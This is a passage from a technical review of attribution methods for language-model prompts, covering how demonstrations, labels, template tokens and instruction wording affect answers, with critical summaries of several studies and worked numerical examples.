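Wang and colleagues suggest in a plain-language summary that unclear or misleading demonstrations may have less influence than expected. The two findings are compatible if we distinguish ambiguous demonstrations from wrong ones. "Let" → "let" fits the right rule but gives little information about it. An arithmetic example that multiplies when the others add may clearly show the wrong rule, so a model that favours clear demonstrations could give it a lot of weight. Neither study tested this directly.

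Jiao, Wang and Hu trained classifiers on the models' internal vectors. These classifiers could detect both the correct and the corrupted rule from the early and middle layers on, but the models became confident in an answer only in late layers. When the researchers asked for the rule itself and decoded a prediction from the last of these layers, one corrupted demonstration lowered the correct rule's probability from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised the wrong rule's from 0 to 0.22. Some late attention heads also sharply reduced their support for the correct answer. A score based only on the earlier task signal would miss any effect these heads have on that signal.

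The experiments also suggest that attention may be a poor measure of how much a demonstration contributed. Across attention heads, the attention a demonstration received was only weakly related to how much corrupting it changed the head's output. Jiao, Wang and Hu looked for heads that scored high on both measures. Disabling eight of them in Llama-3.2-3B improved its accuracy on corrupted prompts by a relative 11%, while disabling random heads slightly reduced it. In Qwen3-4B, the same procedure improved accuracy by less than 1%.

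A developer who finds a contradictory example in a prompt still needs to test whether it caused the error. Self-influence may flag the example that multiplies, but that example would get much the same score whether or not the model's answer depended on it. The developer can correct that one example and run the prompt again to see whether the error goes away.

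## Which parts of an example matter: its text, its label or its format?

A score for a whole demonstration doesn't show which part of it affected the answer. The sample prompt's second demonstration consists of a review about a battery, the label "negative" and the template that joins them. Early experiments suggested that the pairing of review and label hardly mattered, though one would expect the model to learn from it.

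### Random labels and flipped labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models with 0.8 to 175 billion weights on classification and multiple-choice questions. They used 26 datasets for most models and six for the two largest. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, and in one version they replaced every label with one chosen at random from the task's labels. For nearly all models, this lowered performance by at most 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

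Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the demonstrations' inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input, as in the sample prompt, but by at most 2 points when the model compared how probable the input was given each label. Listing only the inputs or only the labels was about as bad as having no demonstrations, or worse.

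A correct format alone could provide much of the benefit of demonstrations. In classification, MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training in in-context learning, kept 95% of that benefit when the demonstrations paired random sentences with random labels from the right set.

But random labels are a weak test of whether a model uses the pairing. In a task with two labels, about half of the random labels are still right by chance, so the prompt doesn't consistently contradict what the model learned in training. Several of the models also did little better than guessing on many datasets, so they had little accuracy to lose. And the averages hide exceptions, such as GPT-J's loss of nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences.

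Flipping every label is a harder test. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the demonstration labels in two-label tasks, with 16 demonstrations per label, but scored answers against the original labels. A model that followed the flipped demonstrations would therefore score below 50%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, where a complete reversal would have given 9.7%. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing. The researchers conclude that only large models can override the usual meanings of labels.

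Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, weakened the ability to follow flipped labels. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions never did worse than random guessing. The tuned versions were, however, better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), training models to treat labels as arbitrary symbols restored the ability to follow flipped labels, even though the training included none.

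In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) later found that flipping labels has large effects in small models too, testing eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film-review sentences correctly when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were flipped. Krishna Kumar concludes that prompting can't override the meanings of labels in models of this size, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. But that rate counts predictions that match both the correct label and the flipped one, which always differ, so it would be zero for any model.

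On the film reviews, 52.6% of the predictions matched the flipped label, so the labels had a large effect even though the model didn't reverse the task. Flipping the labels lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points with one demonstration and by more than 40 with eight. Krishna Kumar tested no more than eight, a quarter of the number in the 2023 study, so longer prompts might have pushed accuracy well below 50%, as happened with the large models in that study. On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy was 71.6% with flipped demonstrations and 40.6% with none, so the model must have gained something from the demonstrations other than the correct pairing of inputs and labels.

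So whether a label matters depends on what replaces it and on what the model already knows. Labels probably matter most when the model can't rely on a familiar task, as in Ye and colleagues' puzzles.

### Saliency maps before and after a change

Accuracy shows the effect of labels over many questions, while attribution scores might show it for a single prompt. *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning with Contrastive Demonstrations and Saliency Maps* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) was a course project at the University of Maryland. The researchers believed they were the first to study in-context learning with explanation methods of this kind. They began with four film reviews as demonstrations, two positive and two negative, and made three contrastive versions. The first had flipped labels. For the second, GPT-4 replaced the sentiment words with neutral ones, and the researchers checked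 the replacements. The third added a short explanation of each label.

They computed scores for 20 test items on two models. They used Integrated Gradients for GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. They used LIME for InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) because they had no access to its weights. LIME fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the prompt, and they used only five copies per prompt to save money.

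| Comparison of average scores | GPT-2 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels against original labels | Lower in 20 of 20 items (p < 0.001) | Higher in 16 of 20 items (p = 0.23) |
| Sentiment words against neutral replacements | Higher in 20 of 20 items (p < 0.001) | Equal or higher in 9 of 20 items (p = 0.17) |

Liu, Xu and colleagues had predicted that flipped labels would become less important in a small model, which ignores them, and more important in a large one, which follows them. The first row seems to fit this prediction, but it can't be used to compare the models because one was explained with Integrated Gradients and the other with LIME, and these methods could give different maps even for the same model.

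The LIME maps are also very rough. A prompt with four reviews and a query has dozens of words, and five altered copies are too few to determine a separate weight for each. The researchers also limited each map to 20 words, so many others scored zero. Erasing each of the four labels in turn would have needed only five runs, including one for the full prompt, and they could have run the same test on GPT-2.

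The InstructGPT result may reflect a real increase that the t-test missed because the changes varied too much in size. A sign test, which ignores the size of each change, gives p ≈ 0.01 for 16 rises out of 20. But all 20 prompts contained the same four demonstrations, so the result might not hold for other demonstrations.

The GPT-2 result is statistically clear but harder to interpret. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that the model attends less to a label that doesn't fit its review. But Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the prompt. If flipping the labels made that difference smaller, the scores of other tokens might have fallen too. Comparing the labels' share of the total score with original and flipped labels would help settle this. GPT-2 was also poor at the task, and with eight demonstrations it answered "negative" to almost everything.

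According to the abstract, flipping labels significantly affects saliency, and the effect is more noticeable in larger models. The data support the first claim only for GPT-2 and don't support the second. There is better evidence that flipping labels matters more than neutralizing sentiment words, but it comes from accuracy, not saliency. Flipping the labels of four demonstrations lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 96% to 73%, while neutral wording had a much smaller effect. With eight flipped demonstrations, accuracy fell to 17%.

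Adding explanations didn't improve accuracy, although GPT-2's scores were slightly higher on average for the explanation tokens than for the reviews. A part of the prompt can therefore have a high score without helping the model answer correctly.

### Which tokens does the query draw on?

Bai and colleagues looked for the important parts inside the model. Their 2026 AAAI conference paper covers several Llama models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The main tests used six tasks, including sorting news by topic, labelling film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt had an instruction and four demonstrations.

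The researchers hid the representations of one type of token at a time from the query, but left the instruction and the demonstrations' labels visible. The table gives the average accuracy for three Llama models and the change in points when they hid each type:

| Tokens hidden from the query | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 70.4% | 81.6% |
| Content words | −2.0 | +0.2 | −1.5 |
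| Stopwords | −9.1 | −2.4 | −4.3 |
| Stopwords, but not the line break | −0.9 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Template tokens | −37.6 | −31.5 | −32.7 |
| Template tokens, but not the line break | −12.8 | −17.9 | −9.2 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that template tokens and stopwords are the most likely to be "performance-critical", meaning that accuracy rises noticeably when the query can draw on them and falls noticeably when it can't. The line break accounts for much of this result. It counted as both a stopword and a template token, so the main tests hid it whenever they hid either group. When an extra test in the appendix kept the line break visible, hiding the other stopwords lowered accuracy by at most 1 point. The template tokens still mattered, but at most about half as much.

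The number of tokens of each type doesn't explain how much that type matters. In the Llama prompts, content words outnumbered template tokens by about four to one. When the query could draw on only ten randomly chosen tokens of one type, plus the labels, Mistral 7B got 76% right with template tokens, 71% with stopwords and 58% with content words.

Gemma 3 4B, the newest model in the study, depended less on any one type. Its average accuracy on three tasks was 81% with template tokens hidden and about 86% with either of the other types hidden. But accuracy was 18% when the query could use only content words and labels. Either stopwords or template tokens were nearly enough without the other, so an erasure test that removed only one of them would underestimate the importance of both.

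#### Hiding a word or deleting it

When Bai and colleagues hid the content words' representations from the query, other tokens had already had a chance to collect information from them. Deleting the words from the prompt removes that chance:

| Content words in the demonstrations | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the query | 57.1% | 72.8% | 70.6% | 80.1% |
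| Deleted from the prompt | 44.3% | 54.9% | 65.1% | 70.4% |

Deleting the content words was worse by 5.5 to 17.9 points. The researchers take this as evidence that information from the content words reaches the query through the template tokens and stopwords. Some of the gap may instead arise because a demonstration with no content words is unlike ordinary text. Replacing each review with a different one would remove the original information and leave a normal prompt.

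The deletion results also agree with Min and colleagues' finding about format. Llama 33B averaged 54.6% without demonstrations and 81.6% with them. The labels, template and stopwords still provided nearly three fifths of that gain when every content word was deleted.

Deleting the template tokens from the whole prompt, including the query, reduced accuracy to 0% for every Llama model on every task. This result is weak evidence of what the models learned from the demonstrations, because without a final "Answer:" they had no cue to produce a label. When the researchers deleted template tokens from the demonstrations only, Llama 33B still got 63% right.

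In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues report a similar role for minor tokens outside few-shot prompts. They found that punctuation and words such as "the" carry a surprising amount of information about the surrounding text. Removing such tokens, even only the irrelevant ones, lowered scores on two benchmarks.

### Where information starts and where it collects

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had already found the same kind of gathering at the labels in *Label Words are Anchors*, which studied GPT2-XL and GPT-J on four classification tasks, with one demonstration per class. They multiplied each attention weight by its gradient to estimate how much the information flow between two tokens mattered. Information moved mainly from the demonstrations' text to their labels in the early layers, and from the labels to the position where the model predicts its answer in later layers.

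To test this, they stopped the labels from attending to any earlier text. This changed the models' predictions considerably in the first five layers but had almost no effect in the last five, presumably because the necessary information had already reached the labels.

The researchers then kept only the stored representations of the label and template tokens, and let the model answer the query with nothing else from the demonstrations. For comparison, they gave the model the text of the same tokens without the reviews. The results for GPT-J were:

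| What the query could draw on | Accuracy | Same answer as with the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 56.8% | 100% |
| Stored representations of label and template tokens | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| Text of the same tokens | 40.8% | 53.5% |
| Stored representations of template and random other tokens | 31.5% | 49.0% |

The second and third rows involve the same tokens. In the second, the tokens had been part of complete demonstrations and could take in information from the reviews. In the third, there were no reviews, and accuracy was 15 points lower. That difference is a rough measure of how much information the tokens had taken in from the reviews.

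Information also collects in tokens other than the labels. Wang, Li and colleagues tried 20 random sets of these tokens, and the set that best preserved the model's answers gave an accuracy of 52.3%. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that template tokens have a similar role.

#### What this does to attribution scores

A small example shows how origin and storage affect different scores. Suppose the only informative word in a demonstration is "warm", and the colon after "Answer" collects its sentiment. Let x be 1 for a pleasant word, −1 for an unpleasant one and 0 for none. Let g be 1 if the colon is present and 0 if it isn't. The final position draws only on what the colon has stored:

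```
f = g · x
```

With both tokens present, f is 1. The methods then give these scores:

| Method | "warm" | Colon |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the final position | 0 | 1 |
| Hiding the token's representation from the final position | 0 | 1 |
| Erasure | 1 | 1 |
| Input × gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Change in f after swapping in "dull", or a dash that works as well as the colon | 2 | 0 |

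Attention and hiding show where the information was when the model used it. A heat map based on either would leave "warm" blank, although the word determines the answer. Erasure and the gradient methods trace the influence back to the input, so they assign importance to "warm". But they assign just as much to the colon, because the model needs both. Only the swap shows that "warm" determines which answer the model gives and that the colon is replaceable.

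A high score on a colon or label may therefore mark a place where the model collected information from elsewhere in the prompt. The beginning-of-sequence token's score in chat prompts is different, because that token's representation is nearly the same whatever the prompt contains.

Swapping works less neatly in real models, because the wording of a template matters too. Bai and colleagues replaced words such as "Article:" and "Answer:" with random strings of letters. Llama 33B's average accuracy fell from 81.6% to 68.2% when every demonstration had the same strings, and to 64.2% when the strings kept changing. Llama 7B fell from 74.8% to 15.5% even with the same strings throughout. Among the three Llama models, the loss shrank from 59 points to 21 and then 13 as size increased. They write that larger models suffer more from the loss of meaning, but this is true only in comparison with OpenLlama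 3B, which lost 5 points. For a fair swap, a researcher should therefore use another natural separator and check that the model does the task equally well with it.

Labels are harder to interpret than colons because a label such as "positive" gives the model information by itself, and its representation also holds information about the review before it. Flipping the label changes the information from the word itself, but can also change how the model interprets the review. Replacing the review and keeping the label, as Gao and Gao did with "foo" and "bar", tests whether the review's content matters.

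Scoring each demonstration as a whole gives its review, colon and label a single score, which avoids the problem if information stays within each demonstration. But Bakalova and colleagues found that later demonstrations also take in information from earlier ones. If the label of the third demonstration holds information that started in the first, an attention-based total will count that information toward the third. A researcher who suspects this can replace only the first review and see whether the answer changes.

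## Which words of an instruction matter?

The sample prompt begins "Decide whether each review is positive or negative." A researcher can find out which of these words matter by changing one at a time and seeing how the output changes. This requires only the model's text output, so it works on commercial models that hide their weights and probabilities. It also works for long answers, if the researcher can score or compare them.

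### Masking a system prompt word by word

Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024), in *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, replaced each word of a system prompt in turn with an underscore. "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python" first becomes "_ concisely and always suggest using Python", for example. The model answers user messages with the original prompt and with each masked one, and a function f turns every answer into a number, such as its length in words. A word's importance is the average size of the change:

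```
importance_k = average of | f(answer, full prompt) − f(answer, word k masked) |
```

The average covers all the user messages and several answers to each. Besides length, the researchers tried a readability formula and similarity to a topic. The choice of f matters because "concisely" may strongly affect an answer's length but have no effect on its topic.

Nobody knows the true importance of each word, so Hackmann and colleagues tested the method by adding phrases with predictable effects, such as "Give a detailed answer". They compared the highest word score in each phrase with the effect of adding the whole phrase. On GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, the two were positively correlated for every phrase and every f.

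The highest word score was usually larger than the effect of the whole phrase, which can happen when two words have opposite effects. The main exception was "Respond in the form of a long story", since adding this phrase usually changed the length of GPT-3.5's answers more than masking any one of its words did. Each word may lengthen the answer by itself, so that masking one leaves much of the effect in place. The researchers suggest instead that the model needs the full phrase, which seems less likely because masking either "long" or "story" would then remove the whole effect.

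The formula also counts random variation as an effect. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so they picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, and answers to the same prompt differed. Suppose the answers' lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 words. Two answers then differ by about 23 words on average, so a word with no effect gets a score of about 23. These differences can't cancel out, because the formula ignores their sign. Some of the correlation may also come from this variation, since a prompt with more variable answers would get higher values for both the word and the phrase.

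### "Think" or "step-by-step"?

Adding "Let's think step-by-step" to a question is a well-known way to improve a model's answers without demonstrations. In *Think or Step-by-Step?*, Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) studied which words make this prompt and six similar ones work. To compute their measure, the ZIP score, they change each word in several ways. GPT-4 proposes synonyms and co-hyponyms (other members of the same category, such as "blue" for "green"), and another variant deletes the word. They discard variants that are ungrammatical or too far from the original, which leaves about nine per word.

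```
ZIP_i = 100 · average of d over all variants of word i and all questions
```

Here d is 1 if the variant changes the model's answer and 0 if it doesn't. For translations, d is the change in BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. If a prompt says "Take a deep breath" and one of two replacements for "breath" changes the answer to a question, the score for that question is 50.

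As a check, Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 20 prompts, each with a known key word, such as "Say the word green". ZIP gave the key word the highest score, or tied it for highest, in 90% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the model. LIME did so in 55% to 80%. But every prompt is an instruction to repeat a word, so a program that picked whichever prompt word appeared in the answer would score 100%.

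The main experiments used 150 questions from each dataset. For "Let's think step-by-step", these words scored highest among those whose effect was statistically significant:

| Model | AQUA-RAT (algebra) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | BIG-bench (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | step-by-step | step-by-step | think |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | step-by-step | step-by-step | step-by-step |
| Mixtral 8x7B | let's | none | let's |
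| Llama 2 70B | let's | none | think |

Gohari Sadr and colleagues conclude that "step-by-step" matters more in mathematics and "think" matters more in common-sense reasoning, but only GPT-4o mini fits that description. Some rankings are also very close. For example, Mixtral's scores on BIG-bench are 58.6 for "let's" and 58.5 for "step-by-step".

ZIP counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a high score doesn't mean that a word helps. On one algebra question, GPT-4o mini got the answer right only after the researchers deleted "step-by-step" from the prompt about taking a deep breath.

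They also asked 15 people to pick the most important words and found that the two OpenAI models matched their choices best. This comparison tests plausibility, and it is an easy test for "Let's think step-by-step" because people could pick up to three words from a list of three.

### Why one changed answer proves little

Suppose a model labels an ambiguous review "positive" in 70% of runs. A user runs the prompt once and gets "positive", then deletes "each" from the instruction and gets "negative". Even if the word has no effect, two runs give different labels with a probability of 0.7 · 0.3 + 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.42. If the user deletes ten irrelevant words, one at a time, and runs each version once, the label will change from "positive" to "negative" for three of them on average. The chance that at least one word looks important is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

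Repeating the runs makes the comparison more precise, but slowly. With 40 runs of each prompt, the difference between the two percentages of "positive" labels has a standard error of about 10 points. Reducing the error to 2.5 points takes about 670 runs of each prompt.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, built repeated runs into their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis. It replaces a word with close substitutes suggested by GPT-4, and the model answers the original prompt and each altered one many times (40 in their sample code). A separate model turns every answer into an embedding, and the method calculates the energy distance between the two sets of answers:

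```
E = 2 · (average distance between answers from different sets)
    − (average distance within the original set)
    − (average distance within the altered set)
```

In the ambiguous-review example, let the distance be 1 for different labels and 0 for equal ones. If deleting the word has no effect, all three averages are 0.42, and E is 0.84 − 0.42 − 0.42 = 0. If the deletion lowers the share of "positive" from 70% to 20%, E is 1.24 − 0.42 − 0.32 = 0.50. The word-importance and ZIP scores use only the comparison between sets, so they include variation unrelated to the word.

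A permutation test checks whether E could be due to chance. It shuffles the answers between the two sets several hundred times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles in which E is at least as large as the real one. Rauba and colleagues average the p-values over a word's substitutes, which can hide an effect. If three substitutes have p-values of 0.01, 0.40 and 0.60, the average is 0.34, even though the first substitute probably did change the answers.

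The method takes a lot of computation. A prompt of 50 different words, with three substitutes for each word, requires 151 versions of the prompt and, at 40 runs per version, 6,040 answers.

Rauba and colleagues compared word rankings across seven models and found little agreement. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and no pair of models exceeded 0.44. The researchers attribute the disagreement to differences between the models, but noise would also produce it. In their medical example, even the five highest-ranked words had no statistically significant effect, and a ranking of such small effects may be mostly chance. Running the analysis twice on the same model would show how much the rankings vary from noise alone.

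#### Do words matter more on hard tasks?

Chance variation also complicates a finding about ZIP scores and difficulty. With "Let's think step-by-step", GPT-4o mini had these results:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Highest ZIP score |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | 96.9% | 3.8 |
| GSM8K | 91.6% | 5.8 |
| AQUA-RAT | 68.3% | 28.4 |

Gohari Sadr and colleagues conclude that prompts have more impact on harder tasks. However, when a model has low confidence in an answer, that answer is likely to change more often even if the prompt stays the same. The researchers reran the original prompt to test which words had a significant effect, but they didn't subtract the disagreement between those reruns from the scores. Subtracting it would show whether the wording itself matters more on harder tasks.

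The evidence is also thin because it comes from only three datasets. Across those datasets, the correlation between accuracy and ZIP score was stronger than −0.99 for each of five prompts. But with three points, two unrelated variables have a correlation beyond ±0.9 more than a quarter of the time.

Running the model at a temperature of 0, where it always picks the most probable token, removes most of the chance variation, but whether the label changes is then a poor measure of how much a word matters. A word that lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label, while one that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.55 doesn't. If the service provides probabilities, comparing them directly avoids both problems for short answers.

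### A synonym, a mask or nothing

The change a researcher makes to a word also determines what the score means. Take the word "short" in "Answer in one short sentence":

| Change | New instruction | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Answer in one brief sentence | Whether the exact wording matters |
| Related word | Answer in one long sentence | Whether the word's meaning matters |
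| Deletion | Answer in one sentence | Whether the word adds to the rest of the instruction |
| Mask | Answer in one _ sentence | How the model responds to a gap |

"Short" could easily score low on the first test, high on the second and low on the third, since a single sentence tends to be short anyway. Masking results are the hardest to interpret, because the model may ignore the underscore, guess the missing word or treat it as a blank to fill in. Deleting a word can also turn the instruction into a different one. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues deleted "green" from "Say the word green", GPT-4o mini answered "Hello".

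ZIP combines three of these tests in one average. Suppose replacing a word with any of four synonyms never changes the answer, but replacing it with any of four related words always does. Its score over these eight variants is 50, the same as for a word where every variant changes half the answers. A developer could safely replace the first word with a synonym, but doing so with the second would be risky.

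Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis replaces words with close substitutes, so it mainly tests the effect of word choice. A word that is essential to the instruction can score near zero if its synonyms produce similar outputs. The scores are useful for finding words that can't be rephrased without changing the output, but they could mislead someone who wants to know which words they can leave out.

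Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a replacement by averaging over every token that could stand in the same place:

```
score_i = log [ p(answer | prompt) / average of p(answer | prompt with token i replaced) ]
```

The average is weighted by the probability the model assigns to each possible token, including the original, given the rest of the prompt. Computing it requires access to those probabilities.

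It also gives low scores to predictable words. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.5 when the instruction is "Reply in French" and almost 0 with any other language. If the model gives "French" a 10% probability in that position, the answer's average probability across the possible words is 0.05, and the score is log(0.5/0.05) = 2.3. If an earlier sentence about a French class raises the probability of "French" to 99%, the score is only 0.01. Swapping "French" for "German" would change the answer in both prompts, but in the second the word adds almost no information to the rest of the text.

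### Words, phrases or sections

A system prompt can be hundreds of words long, and the "long story" example shows that a single word may be too small a unit. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) scores each token, then adds up those scores for words, sentences or larger components. The version that worked best masks one token at a time and uses embeddings to measure how much the meaning of the answer changes. Replacing the highest-scored words with random ones changed GPT-3.5's sentiment labels in 70% of cases, compared with 8% for the lowest-scored words.

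Ten developers then rated the explanations. In 42 of 50 ratings, they agreed that an explanation was reasonable and accurate. The average rating was 4.2 out of 5 overall but 3.5 for a 33-word mathematics prompt, and one developer commented that the number of tokens made long prompts hard to interpret. Adding up the token scores within each component simplifies the display but, as with demonstrations, can favour long components.

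The developers also used the scores to shorten prompts, and rated the scores helpful for this in 16 of 20 ratings. One developer deleted a requirement not to use augmented assignment (such as "x += 1") because it had a low score. This is risky, since a low score may mean that the model ignored the requirement. The ratings also don't show whether the shortened prompts still produced the code the developers wanted.

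Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* that a requirement can score low either because the model ignored it or because the model would have satisfied it anyway. Their method, FeatureSHAP, treats each section of a prompt as one unit from the start. When the task is to write code, GPT-4.1 mini divides the prompt into sections, such as a summary of the task or a single constraint. FeatureSHAP deletes sections, measures how similar the new code is to the original code, and estimates Shapley values from the results.

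For these prompts it needed about seven altered prompts per explanation, compared with 142 for TokenSHAP, a similar method that scores tokens. With GPT-4.1 nano, this cut the time from 51 seconds to 15. But exact Shapley values for seven sections would require all 128 combinations, and seven runs are only about enough to delete each section once. The scores therefore probably have the same difficulty with redundant sections as erasure does.

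Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP by inserting an irrelevant section from another prompt. Depending on the model, the inserted section received an average of 0.9% to 2.5% of the total attribution with FeatureSHAP and 6.7% to 10.7% with TokenSHAP. This is a weak test of FeatureSHAP, because the researchers kept only cases where the output was identical with and without the inserted text. Erasure would therefore give that text a score of zero, since deleting it restores the original prompt. GPT-5 mini, asked to guess the scores from the prompt and output alone, gave the irrelevant section only 1.4% to 2.8%.

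In a survey, 37 people rated six FeatureSHAP explanations. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. Most participants were students, and seven worked in industry. The faithfulness question asked whether people agreed that the highlighted sections mattered most to the output, so the answers measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but neglected the others.

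To save time on long prompts, Hackmann and colleagues suggest masking whole sections first, then paragraphs, sentences and words within the sections that matter. If each masked prompt is run once, a 500-word prompt with ten equal sections could take 10 runs for the sections and 50 for the words in the most important one, instead of 500. This approach can miss words whose effects cancel out. For example, masking a whole section that asks for both "detailed" and "concise" answers might have little effect on their length, although deleting either word alone would change it.

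### An average over many inputs

Suppose a system prompt includes "Always reply in English", and 95 of 100 user messages are in English. Deleting that instruction might change the language of the other five replies, an average effect of 5%. That average may help a developer decide whether to keep the instruction, but a user who wrote in French and got an English reply needs to know the effect on that one message, where the instruction determined the language.

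ZIP scores have the same limitation. A score of 28 could mean that changing a word alters the answer to every question 28% of the time, or that it alters the answers to the same 28% of questions every time. The published experiments on word importance in system prompts avoided this ambiguity only because they used one user message per prompt, though the method allows many. To explain a particular answer, a researcher has to run the original and altered instructions repeatedly on the same user message.

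## Can attribution explain why rewording a prompt changes the answer?

If one wording of an instruction produces "positive" and another produces "negative", a user wants to know what caused the difference. Scores for single instruction words measure how much the answer to one prompt depends on each word, but the user has to compare two complete prompts and their answers.

### How often a rewording changes the answer

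Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed any that seemed to change the meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the checks in 92% to 98% of cases. The models ran without random sampling. The table gives the share of questions for which different wordings led to conflicting labels:

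| Model | SimpleQA (facts) | TruthfulQA (facts) | GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30% | 21% | 15% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35% | 26% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8% | 41% | 48% | 27% |

Each answer to a factual question was labelled correct, incorrect or not attempted. A model therefore counts as inconsistent if it declined to answer one of the wordings, but not if it gave two different wrong answers. Qwen3 0.6B looks stable on SimpleQA partly because it got none of the questions right.

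Average accuracy hides most of this variation, since it usually moved by less than 5 points. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% both with the original wording and with a majority vote over all the wordings, yet the two gave different labels for 23% of the questions.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* and found that 15% to 30% of multiple-choice questions got at least two different answers across six wordings. Rewording a system prompt has a similar effect. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used gemini-3.1-flash-lite to label 1,000 tasks as exposed to automation or not. With three reworded system prompts, 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the labels matched the originals.

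Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested Gemma-2 on science questions with 12 prompt templates. When they took the most probable option as the answer, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the full written answers, the standard deviation was half a point. They conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. But individual answers can change even when accuracy is steady. When people graded a sample of answers from six benchmarks, only 73% of the questions got the same grade with all 12 templates.

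The scoring problem affects attribution too, because most methods explain the probability of one fixed token. A new wording can lower the probability of "B" simply because the model now begins its reply with "The answer is".

Rewording a prompt can change fewer answers when the model is very accurate. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 answered 97% to 99% of law-school admission questions correctly, whether they had no system prompt, an expert persona or a constrained answer format. If at most 3% of answers are wrong under each of two prompts, at most 6% of questions can switch between right and wrong. This limit doesn't apply to opinion questions, which have no correct answers. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions. DeepSeek Reasoner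 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, and Llama 3 70B was among the less stable, so size alone doesn't determine stability.

### Why two heat maps do not explain the difference

Attribution scores for one prompt don't cover words that appear only in its reworded version. Scoring both prompts and comparing the results covers those words too. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) shows attribution heat maps for several similar phrasings of a prompt to GPT-3.5, and the patterns differ noticeably. Comparing such maps can be misleading, however, even when each map is correct.

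Suppose the model's preference for "positive" is a·s, where a depends on a verb in the instruction and s on the word "superb" in the review. With the original verb, a = 1 and s = 1. A new verb lowers a to 0.5 and leaves the review unchanged. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives:

| | Verb | "superb" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| New wording | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
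| Difference | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

The comparison assigns half of the change to "superb", although only the verb changed. Using the original prompt as the baseline for the new one works better. The path then runs from one wording to the other, and because "superb" stays the same throughout, the verb gets the full −0.50.

This works directly only when the new prompt replaces tokens one for one. If the rewording adds, removes or reorders words, a researcher can treat each edit as a unit and run prompts with some of the edits applied. Take a rewording that changes both the verb in the instruction and "Answer:" to "Label:", with these invented values for the lead of "positive" over "negative" in log-probability:

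| Edits applied | Lead of "positive" |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| New verb only | 1.8 |
| "Label:" only | 1.5 |
| Both | −0.5 |

Neither edit changes the answer by itself, but together they do. The Shapley value of the new verb is −1.1, the average of its effect when it is added first (−0.2) and when it is added second (−2.0). The value for "Label:" is −1.4. The two add up to the full change of −2.5, and every prompt in the calculation is one a person might write.

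Comparing two heat maps also assumes that the method is equally faithful on both prompts, but in Basu and Chakraborty's tests on GPT-2, faithfulness results varied a lot with the prompt's wording.

### Do steadier prompts have a different pattern of scores?

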